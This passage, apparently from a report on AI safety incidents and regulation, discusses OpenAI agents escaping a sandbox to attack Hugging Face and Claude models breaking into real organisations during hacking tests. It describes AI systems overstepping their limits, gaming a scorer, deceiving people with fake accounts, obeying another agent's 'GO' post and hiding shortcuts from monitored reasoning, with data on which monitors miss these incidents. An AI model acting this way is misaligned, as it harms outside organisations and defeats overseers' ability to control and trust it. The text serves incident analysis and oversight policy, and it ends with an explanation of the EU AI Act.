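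METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the clearest account of the agents' motives. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

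Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden code for any exercise without solving it. Their instructions were to use only the intended weakness, and they assumed the automated scorer would check that they had. So they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and the break-in could not have improved their scores.

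OpenAI's technical report emphasizes agents looking for solutions online more. METR's explanation is better supported because it draws on the agents' written reasoning at the time, and OpenAI's shorter account also includes that explanation.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The hesitating agent treated this post as permission. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, but apparently not to ask whether those agents had any authority.

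### OpenAI's conclusions

OpenAI wrote that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and recommended several overlapping and independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack. Because systems change and people introduce gaps by accident, it also recommended that companies keep testing whether their security guarantees still hold, using their own AI agents as attackers.

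The company made these arguments for layering safeguards and renewing them just after seeing what happens without them. The timeline supports layering because little could stop the agents once they had escaped the sandbox, and it supports renewal because the July 5 repair lasted less than two days.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's public products. If that reduction had applied evenly in July, fewer than 7 agents would have joined the attack instead of about 700.

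The true effect could have been larger or smaller than this suggests. The agents recruited one another, so a handful might never have formed a group. But a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest, so even a rare lapse can matter when tens of thousands of agents are running. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary.

OpenAI says the monitors it was running by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because many agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so it was partly testing them on the case it had tuned them for. Future agents may also leave less obvious evidence.

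### Outside scrutiny

OpenAI announced its role on July 21, a day after connecting its agents to the break-in. The company was much quicker and more candid than Cruise had been. Still, Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who considered the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" and noted that the law on hacking by AI is unclear.

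People in the AI industry quickly called for more detail, and OpenAI responded by promising a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. The technical report, released on August 26, gives a detailed timeline but leaves out the exact instructions that researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

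METR published its findings on the same day. Two of its staff and one Redwood researcher had spent six days at OpenAI, on these terms:

- METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.
- OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material came from July 7 or later.
- The team answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. The effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.
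- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report said so.

The researchers received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

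On the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The commenter argued that OpenAI could edit the text and could refuse to invite METR next time if it disliked the result. Another commenter objected that the team was too small, the investigation was too short, and the main model was unavailable for experiments.

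In reply, another reader pointed out that OpenAI had originally agreed to two days and twice invited the researchers back when their data was incomplete. METR had already addressed part of the criticism in a footnote. It admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

The findings about the agents are credible because they are unflattering to OpenAI and METR explains how it reached them. But OpenAI decided what the researchers could investigate. The decision of June 27 and the repair of July 5 both fell within the agreed dates, yet OpenAI did not ask METR to examine why staff let the tests continue. All public information about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

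METR wants investigators to have more access than it had at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. For the worst incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and examine the training data. At OpenAI, it could not run the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. The LessWrong commenter who disputed METR's independence suggested giving a neutral body the kind of access the NTSB has, by law if necessary.

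### The repairs and their effect

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and removed the package service from the research environment. By July 25 it had halted the main model and others derived from it, but four days later staff found and shut down one more version from the same family. The company also paused some of its training. Its longer-term changes match the failures fairly closely.

| Weakness in the summer | OpenAI's change |
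|---|---|
| One shared service connected the agents to each other and to the internet | Separate layers of isolation for high-risk work, with no direct or indirect internet access |
| No monitor read the agents' reasoning during the tests | Monitoring of all tool-using training and tests for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so |
| Staff let a run continue after a genuine alert | A severe alert means pausing the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it is false |
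| Warnings did not reach the people in charge | Rules on when to report a concern, which teams respond, and who can stop or restart a run |
| Agents pursued impossible exercises by any means | Training that rewards them for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |

On July 19, the 30-minute rule could have made a large difference. Assuming the alert reached staff immediately, they would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. It is less clear whether the rule would have helped on June 27, because the responders knew that alert was genuine but did not consider it serious enough to stop the run. The result would have depended on how OpenAI graded the alert.

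False alarms could weaken the rule. Suppose a test involves 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 1,000. Staff would spend 15 hours checking the 30 false alarms at half an hour each. Another LessWrong commenter worried about this kind of workload. Staff may also take alerts less seriously, as has happened in hospitals with a sepsis alarm that is usually wrong.

Monitoring is also expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing at about 20%. A company that falls behind its competitors will be tempted to save that money, particularly if months pass without a serious alert.

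By autumn OpenAI was testing its new defences with its own strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, these models found ways to escape reinforced sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The company then described how it was resuming its most advanced training with stronger defences. The tests were worthwhile because they exposed weaknesses without harming another company. They also showed that the redesigned environment needed further repairs, which supports OpenAI's argument for continual testing.

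EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November 18 OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools. Training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also halt a research run within 35 seconds of giving the order. That would have shortened the last step in July, but most of the delay came in the two weeks between the June 27 alert and the breach, when nobody gave a final order to stop.

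Almost all the evidence about these changes still comes from OpenAI. The October tests show that it looks for holes in its sandboxes, and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it will sometimes give up a launch. Neither shows whether a warning from a junior team would now reach someone with the authority to stop a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration. For now, its staff would write the argument and its managers would decide whether to accept it.

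## Claude's break-ins during outside tests, and what independent reviewers found

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests, and Anthropic found that Claude models had also entered the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to escape their sandbox, but Claude only had to use an internet connection left open by mistake.

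The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The contractor Irregular built the environments. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products.

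| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model chose a plan that needed a public software registry | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one firm's credentials to enter its database | Time ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and copied and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
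| An internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | Entered another organisation's machine and read one person's data | The model used up its computing allowance |

Three of the models were stuck when they started looking elsewhere, much like the OpenAI agents with unsolved exercises. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end the task as soon as it lost its target, and seven more times later, but the command for doing so did not work.

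### How Anthropic found the incidents

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, identified three incidents the next day, and described them a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Those three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for the most part it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If it had read a random tenth of these runs, the chance of including even one of the six would have been

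1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47,

or 47%, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened. The victims were no better placed. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its intruders before OpenAI did.

The first search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had used an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts, but the agent overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing files for METR, which had also investigated the OpenAI attack and had not yet started its investigation of Anthropic's incidents. The fourth incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

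Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is fairly reassuring because the review caught all four. But one Claude model was reviewing others, and Anthropic later found that a different monitor built on Claude would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

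### The contractor as a weak point

The same contractor built the tests in all four cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" and notes that it had linked breaches at three AI companies to one vendor over the summer. When several developers buy tests from one supplier, a single mistake by that supplier can cause failures at all of them.

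Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm it hired knew about the open connection until July, although hiring the firm should have added a second check. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the connections before the tests, watched the logs live or read the transcripts more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the contractor's environment. Its own security drive that spring had extended monitoring to its staff's coding agents but missed tests, "and third-party evaluations above all".

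Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new rules for the testers:

- Before every evaluation, they verify that the environment has no internet access, unless the test requires it.
- They have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision.
- They confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- They state what is in and out of bounds, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a description ("You do not have internet access").
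- A live monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model leaves the permitted area.

The third rule addresses a cause of the behaviour, while most of the others are meant to contain it. But testers can't always follow the third rule, because developers want some exercises that are too hard for current models, and a model can't distinguish a hard exercise from a broken one.

### Why the diagnosis changed

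In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they kept describing real systems as simulated. Anthropic considered this arguably reasonable because the instructions had ruled out internet access. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company made a similar argument in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

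In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and changed its mind. It now identified two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on. The other was recklessness, meaning they were willing to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

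To check the written reasoning against other evidence, researchers showed each piece of information Mythos 5 had received during its run separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly identified about 1% as real during the run. It was therefore able to recognise the real internet but hardly ever did so while pursuing its plan.

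They also re-ran the test from the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, with clearer signs that the registry was real. The share of re-runs in which the model acknowledged that the registry might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted only because it mistakenly believed the registry wasn't real, correcting that belief should have changed its behaviour.

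When researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 steps, so a limit stated in the opening instructions could lose its effect, although it might also keep the model from straying in the first place.

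The research model's case weakened the most hopeful part of the July account. Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model stopped by itself when it realised its target was real. When researchers re-ran that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If every ten steps carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 steps, but it might have carried on indefinitely if its decisions were linked.

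Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission. Each time researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded that nobody had.

The evidence for recklessness is strong because it rests on what the models did. There is weaker evidence that Mythos 5 privately doubted its own claim that its surroundings were simulated. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found signs of the thought "this is real" at 19% of the steps where it wrote that claim. But the output of these tools is sometimes wrong, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

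### A choice made in training

Anthropic found no single origin for the biased reasoning, but it identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task and one without them. Employees suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and they found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but its results were within the range Anthropic had seen before, so Anthropic chose it as Mythos 5.

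Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In both this decision and OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update, the opinion of people who liked using the model outweighed a small warning sign. In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training from a midway point with more of these exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

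The models' fault arose in training, and two companies introduced the environment's fault when they set up a test. Pre-release evaluation was supposed to catch the models' fault, but Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated.

### Replaying the situation with newer models

Anthropic later built such an exercise in an entirely simulated internet and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

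The newer models did clearly better than Mythos 5, but not clearly better than the models before it. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22% in the same exercise. The improvement was more convincing in a second exercise, which measured how often models tried to escape from a sandbox during ordinary programming work. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

These rates don't predict what would happen in real use. Another AI system ran each exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions occur outside a test. The newer models also did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were fake. A model that behaves recklessly in a simulation it recognises might be careful on the real internet, but it might also mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, and act recklessly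 there too.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in August in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have noticed they were being evaluated, which makes their good results hard to interpret.

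### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran records of the first three incidents past several of its monitors.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for sandbox escapes | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Hacking filters from public products | Block it | Block it | Block it |
| "Auto mode", which checks a coding agent's actions one by one | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 7% | Denies 55% |
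| Later review of the transcript, including the model's reasoning | Flags about 1% of actions and probably misses the incident | Flags the incident | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |
| The same review without the reasoning | Flags about 50% | Flags nothing | No figure |

The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. Anthropic built the live monitor in response to these incidents, so we should expect it to catch them. The public filters would have stopped every run near the start because the instructions describe a hacking exercise, so the filters were not useful in these tests.

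The last two rows are the most informative. The reviewing model accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Without those statements, it flagged about half of the actions. In the research model's case, the reviewer needed the reasoning, because the actions alone did not show that anyone had come to harm. A developer would therefore do better to run the review twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate whatever either version flags.

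### When one safeguard weakens another

A new safeguard can weaken an existing one. The sentence about internet access in Claude's instructions is a small example. It would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but in an open one it gave the models a reason to dismiss whatever looked real. This made them less cautious when nothing else was protecting outsiders.

Google reported a clearer case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which alone would have looked like a success, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty seems to have taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would find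 less. Google gives this as an example of why it does not deliberately penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Anthropic made a related mistake when it accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It found the problem before a month-long freeze on changes to its training environments in April 2026, and has since added technical measures to make it less likely. The company has not linked these runs to the break-ins, and they may have played no part. Still, anyone who relies on a monitor that reads reasoning needs to know whether training has shaped that reasoning, which the monitor can't detect.

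### Isolation or good behaviour

Anthropic's September assessment says the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also says that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". These statements are compatible, but the first suggests prioritizing isolation and the second suggests prioritizing Claude's own behavior.

For tests like these, improving isolation currently looks more worthwhile than improving the model's behavior. Suppose a contractor runs 10,000 exercises, 1% of them have an open connection by mifstake, and the model does serious harm in 82% of those, or 82 runs. A better-behaved model with a 33% rate would reduce the number to 33. Checking connections well enough that only 0.1% are open would reduce it to about 8, even with the worse model, and doing both would leave about 3. The 1% is invented, and the 82% and 33%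 come from an exercise meant to provoke harm, but a connection is much easier to check than a model's character.

This argument has limits. Isolation would not have prevented the British incident, because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that had no direct connection to the internet. Most customers want agents that can use the internet, so a company can't rely on isolation once it releases a model. Anthropic's first statement is true of these four incidents, but the second matters more after testing, and judging by the replays, Anthropic has not yet achieved it.

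### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports that assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR reviews some of them. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. Anthropic shared an unredacted version of the report and other private material, which METR combined with public evidence and its own tests of the model.

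METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found the argument for that conclusion less convincing. It thought some of the claims were weak without further analysis, and that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed problems because the model could detect that it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. It was confident in the low risk estimate partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

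An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system in January, but nobody knew about it in March. The break-in supports METR's suspicion about undetected misbehaviour and shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence when nobody has searched for them. It does not refute METR's conclusion, since it was far from a catastrophe and involved an unfinished version in a test.

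By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. The report also disclosed that a classifier for chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on the new estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

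The independent reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the report's internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

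That reason for agreement is fragile. If the risk is low only because models have limited ability, the conclusion will stop holding once a model is capable enough, and outsiders may struggle to tell when that has happened. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Because the check tested ability, it was unlikely to reveal the recklessness.

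METR similarly found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI speeding up AI research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

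### Access and its limits

For the November review METR had far more access, including extensive private data. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out where it could, but readers have to trust its judgement about how that evidence supports its conclusions.

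On October 15, three weeks before METR published these two studies, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. The November study shows that a company without a veto may still be able to remove much of a report's evidence.

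METR's investigation of the break-ins falls under a separate agreement, initially for eight weeks. It covers all four incidents, and METR can see transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This investigation is broader than METR's inquiry at OpenAI, where it could examine only a few weeks. No findings appear to be public yet, and the newest entries on METR's *Updates* page in early November included none. Apart from one transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic released for others to study, nearly everything known about the four incidents comes from the company itself.

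Even with full access, reviewers might not be able to tell how safe the models are. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. An outside investigator can establish what Claude did in January or who failed to check a connection, but has no agreed way to predict how the next model will behave when a safeguard fails.

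## The EU AI Act: lifecycle duties in law

METR could examine OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed. In the European Union, a public authority can now demand information from them and fine them for breaking the rules. These powers come from the Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes few requirements on most other uses of AI. It sets detailed lifecycle duties for "high-risk" systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Examples are systems that select job applicants, assess borrowers or control medical devices. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

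### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first were due to start. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from an independent information site, puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

| Duties | Original start | Start now |
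|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged; the Commission can enforce them since August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the amendment after consultations in 2025 revealed problems in putting the Act into practice.

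A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. An old recruitment program could therefore remain exempt for years, and its provider would have a reason not to improve it.

### A recruitment system before release

Suppose that in January 2028 a software company starts selling a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The program runs on another firm's language model. The software company is the provider, and a supermarket chain that buys the program is the deployer. The companies and their numbers are invented, but the duties come from the Act.

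The provider begins with risk management, for which the official text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page calls for "a continuous iterative process" throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider identifies the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduces them through design where it can, and informs the deployer about those that remain. It then repeats these steps with evidence from real use.

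One foreseeable risk is that the program marks down people who took time off to raise children. The provider has to set limits in advance and test the program against them before release. For example, it might allow the shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women to differ by at most three percentage points. The Act does not specify that number. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and the provider judges whether it is.

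Five more articles cover data, records and human oversight:

- Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative data, and a search for biases that could lead to discrimination.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation before the sale, which the provider then keeps up to date.
- Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life.
- Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's accuracy, limits and known risks to the deployer.
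- Article 14 requires a design that lets people monitor the system, override its outputs and stop it.

Article 10 addresses the fault in the imaginary bank's loan model, whose records contained very few self-employed borrowers. The bank would still have had to think of checking whether that group was underrepresented.

Human oversight can fail even when the recruiter has every power that Article 14 describes. If 400 people apply for a job and she reads only the 40 CVs that the program ranks highest, she won't notice any mistakes among the other 360. Suppose the program wrongly rejected 18 of those applicants. If she also read 20 of the rejected CVs at random, she would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake. The Act does not require this kind of sampling, but a good provider could build it into the program.

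Article 17 requires a written quality management system that covers responsibilities, design, testing, changes to the AI system and incident reporting. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will already have some of this.

The last step before the sale is a conformity assessment, in which the provider demonstrates that the system meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of recruitment systems carry out this assessment themselves, so the recruitment program can go on sale without independent review. The same applies to most other listed uses, including credit and education. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and the Commission can later extend that requirement to other uses.

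### The employer's duties

Article 26 requires the supermarket chain to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and tell the provider about risks it discovers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The chain must also tell applicants that it uses the program.

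A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86. *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, says the explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help the applicant challenge their own rejection, but it is unlikely to reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess borrowers or price life and health insurance. The supermarket chain is therefore exempt, but a city that used the same program to hire staff would need an assessment. The city would identify who could be harmed, how staff would supervise the program, and how the city would respond if harm occurred. According to a notice on the European Commission's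 *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated in November, the Commission is still collecting comments on a draft questionnaire for these assessments.

Such an assessment would not have given Amsterdam's Participation Council the power to block a system. The Act gives affected people no such power and leaves the deployer to decide whether the risks are worth taking.

### A change that triggers a new assessment

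Two years after the launch, the developer of the language model retires it, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The provider must move the recruitment program to a newer model and work out whether the change is a "substantial modification", which would require a new conformity assessment.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a substantial change. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

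| Change to the recruitment program | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within limits that the original documentation set | No, because the provider planned it |
| A clearer layout on the recruiter's screen | Normally no |
| A new language model | Yes, if it affects compliance |
| Selecting employees for redundancy instead of applicants for jobs | Yes, because the purpose changes |

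The planned retraining resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the FDA reviews the limits in advance, whereas the recruitment provider approves its own. If the supermarket chain makes a substantial modification itself, it takes on the duties of a provider, including the assessment.

The new language model is the hardest case because the Act gives two slightly different tests. Under the definition, the change must actually affect compliance. *Recital 128*, a part of the Act's introduction reproduced on the European Commission's site, calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, such as a change of software architecture. Recitals guide interpretation but do not override the articles.

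In this example, the provider tests the new version and finds that the gap between men and women has grown from two percentage points to five. That exceeds the provider's limit of three, so the provider must correct the program and repeat the assessment. If the gap had stayed at two points, the provider might have skipped the new assessment, and nobody outside the company would have checked that decision.

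### Monitoring and incident reports

Suppose the provider corrects the gap and releases the new version, but nobody has tested how it treats applicants with foreign diplomas. It shortlists 15% of them, down from 30%. Each employer sees too few of these applicants to notice the drop quickly, but the provider could spot it by pooling records from all its customers.

Article 72, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to collect and analyse evidence about the system's performance throughout its life. But it refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the provider could struggle to get their records. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

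Once the provider notices that its system marks down foreign diplomas, it may have to report a serious incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Marking down foreign diplomas could fall under the last of these, as indirect discrimination on ethnic grounds.

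The European Commission's *Article 73* text says the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it finds a likely link to the system, and within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the Commission considers an indirect link enough. This matters in recruitment because the employer makes the final decision, so the provider could otherwise blame the employer for every rejection.

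The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. OpenAI's July repair, which erased the agents' messages as a side effect, shows why this rule is sensible, although Article 73 did not apply to that incident.

The fault in the recruitment program arose during the change. The provider missed it in testing and found it later through monitoring. Restoring the old version would be the fastest repair, but the language model it needs is no longer available. The provider may have to switch off the ranking until it corrects the new version.

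The reporting deadlines help only after someone has noticed the harm. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of Claude's break-ins, and a 15-day limit on reporting would not have shortened that delay. Article 72 is therefore more important than Article 73 for finding faults, since Article 73 mainly ensures that they are reported to the authorities.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

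Article 55 places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models because these models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 1848's copy of the Commission's announcement, lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks.

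Article 55 is brief, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and other parties contributed. Following the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act, though companies that do not sign must still comply.

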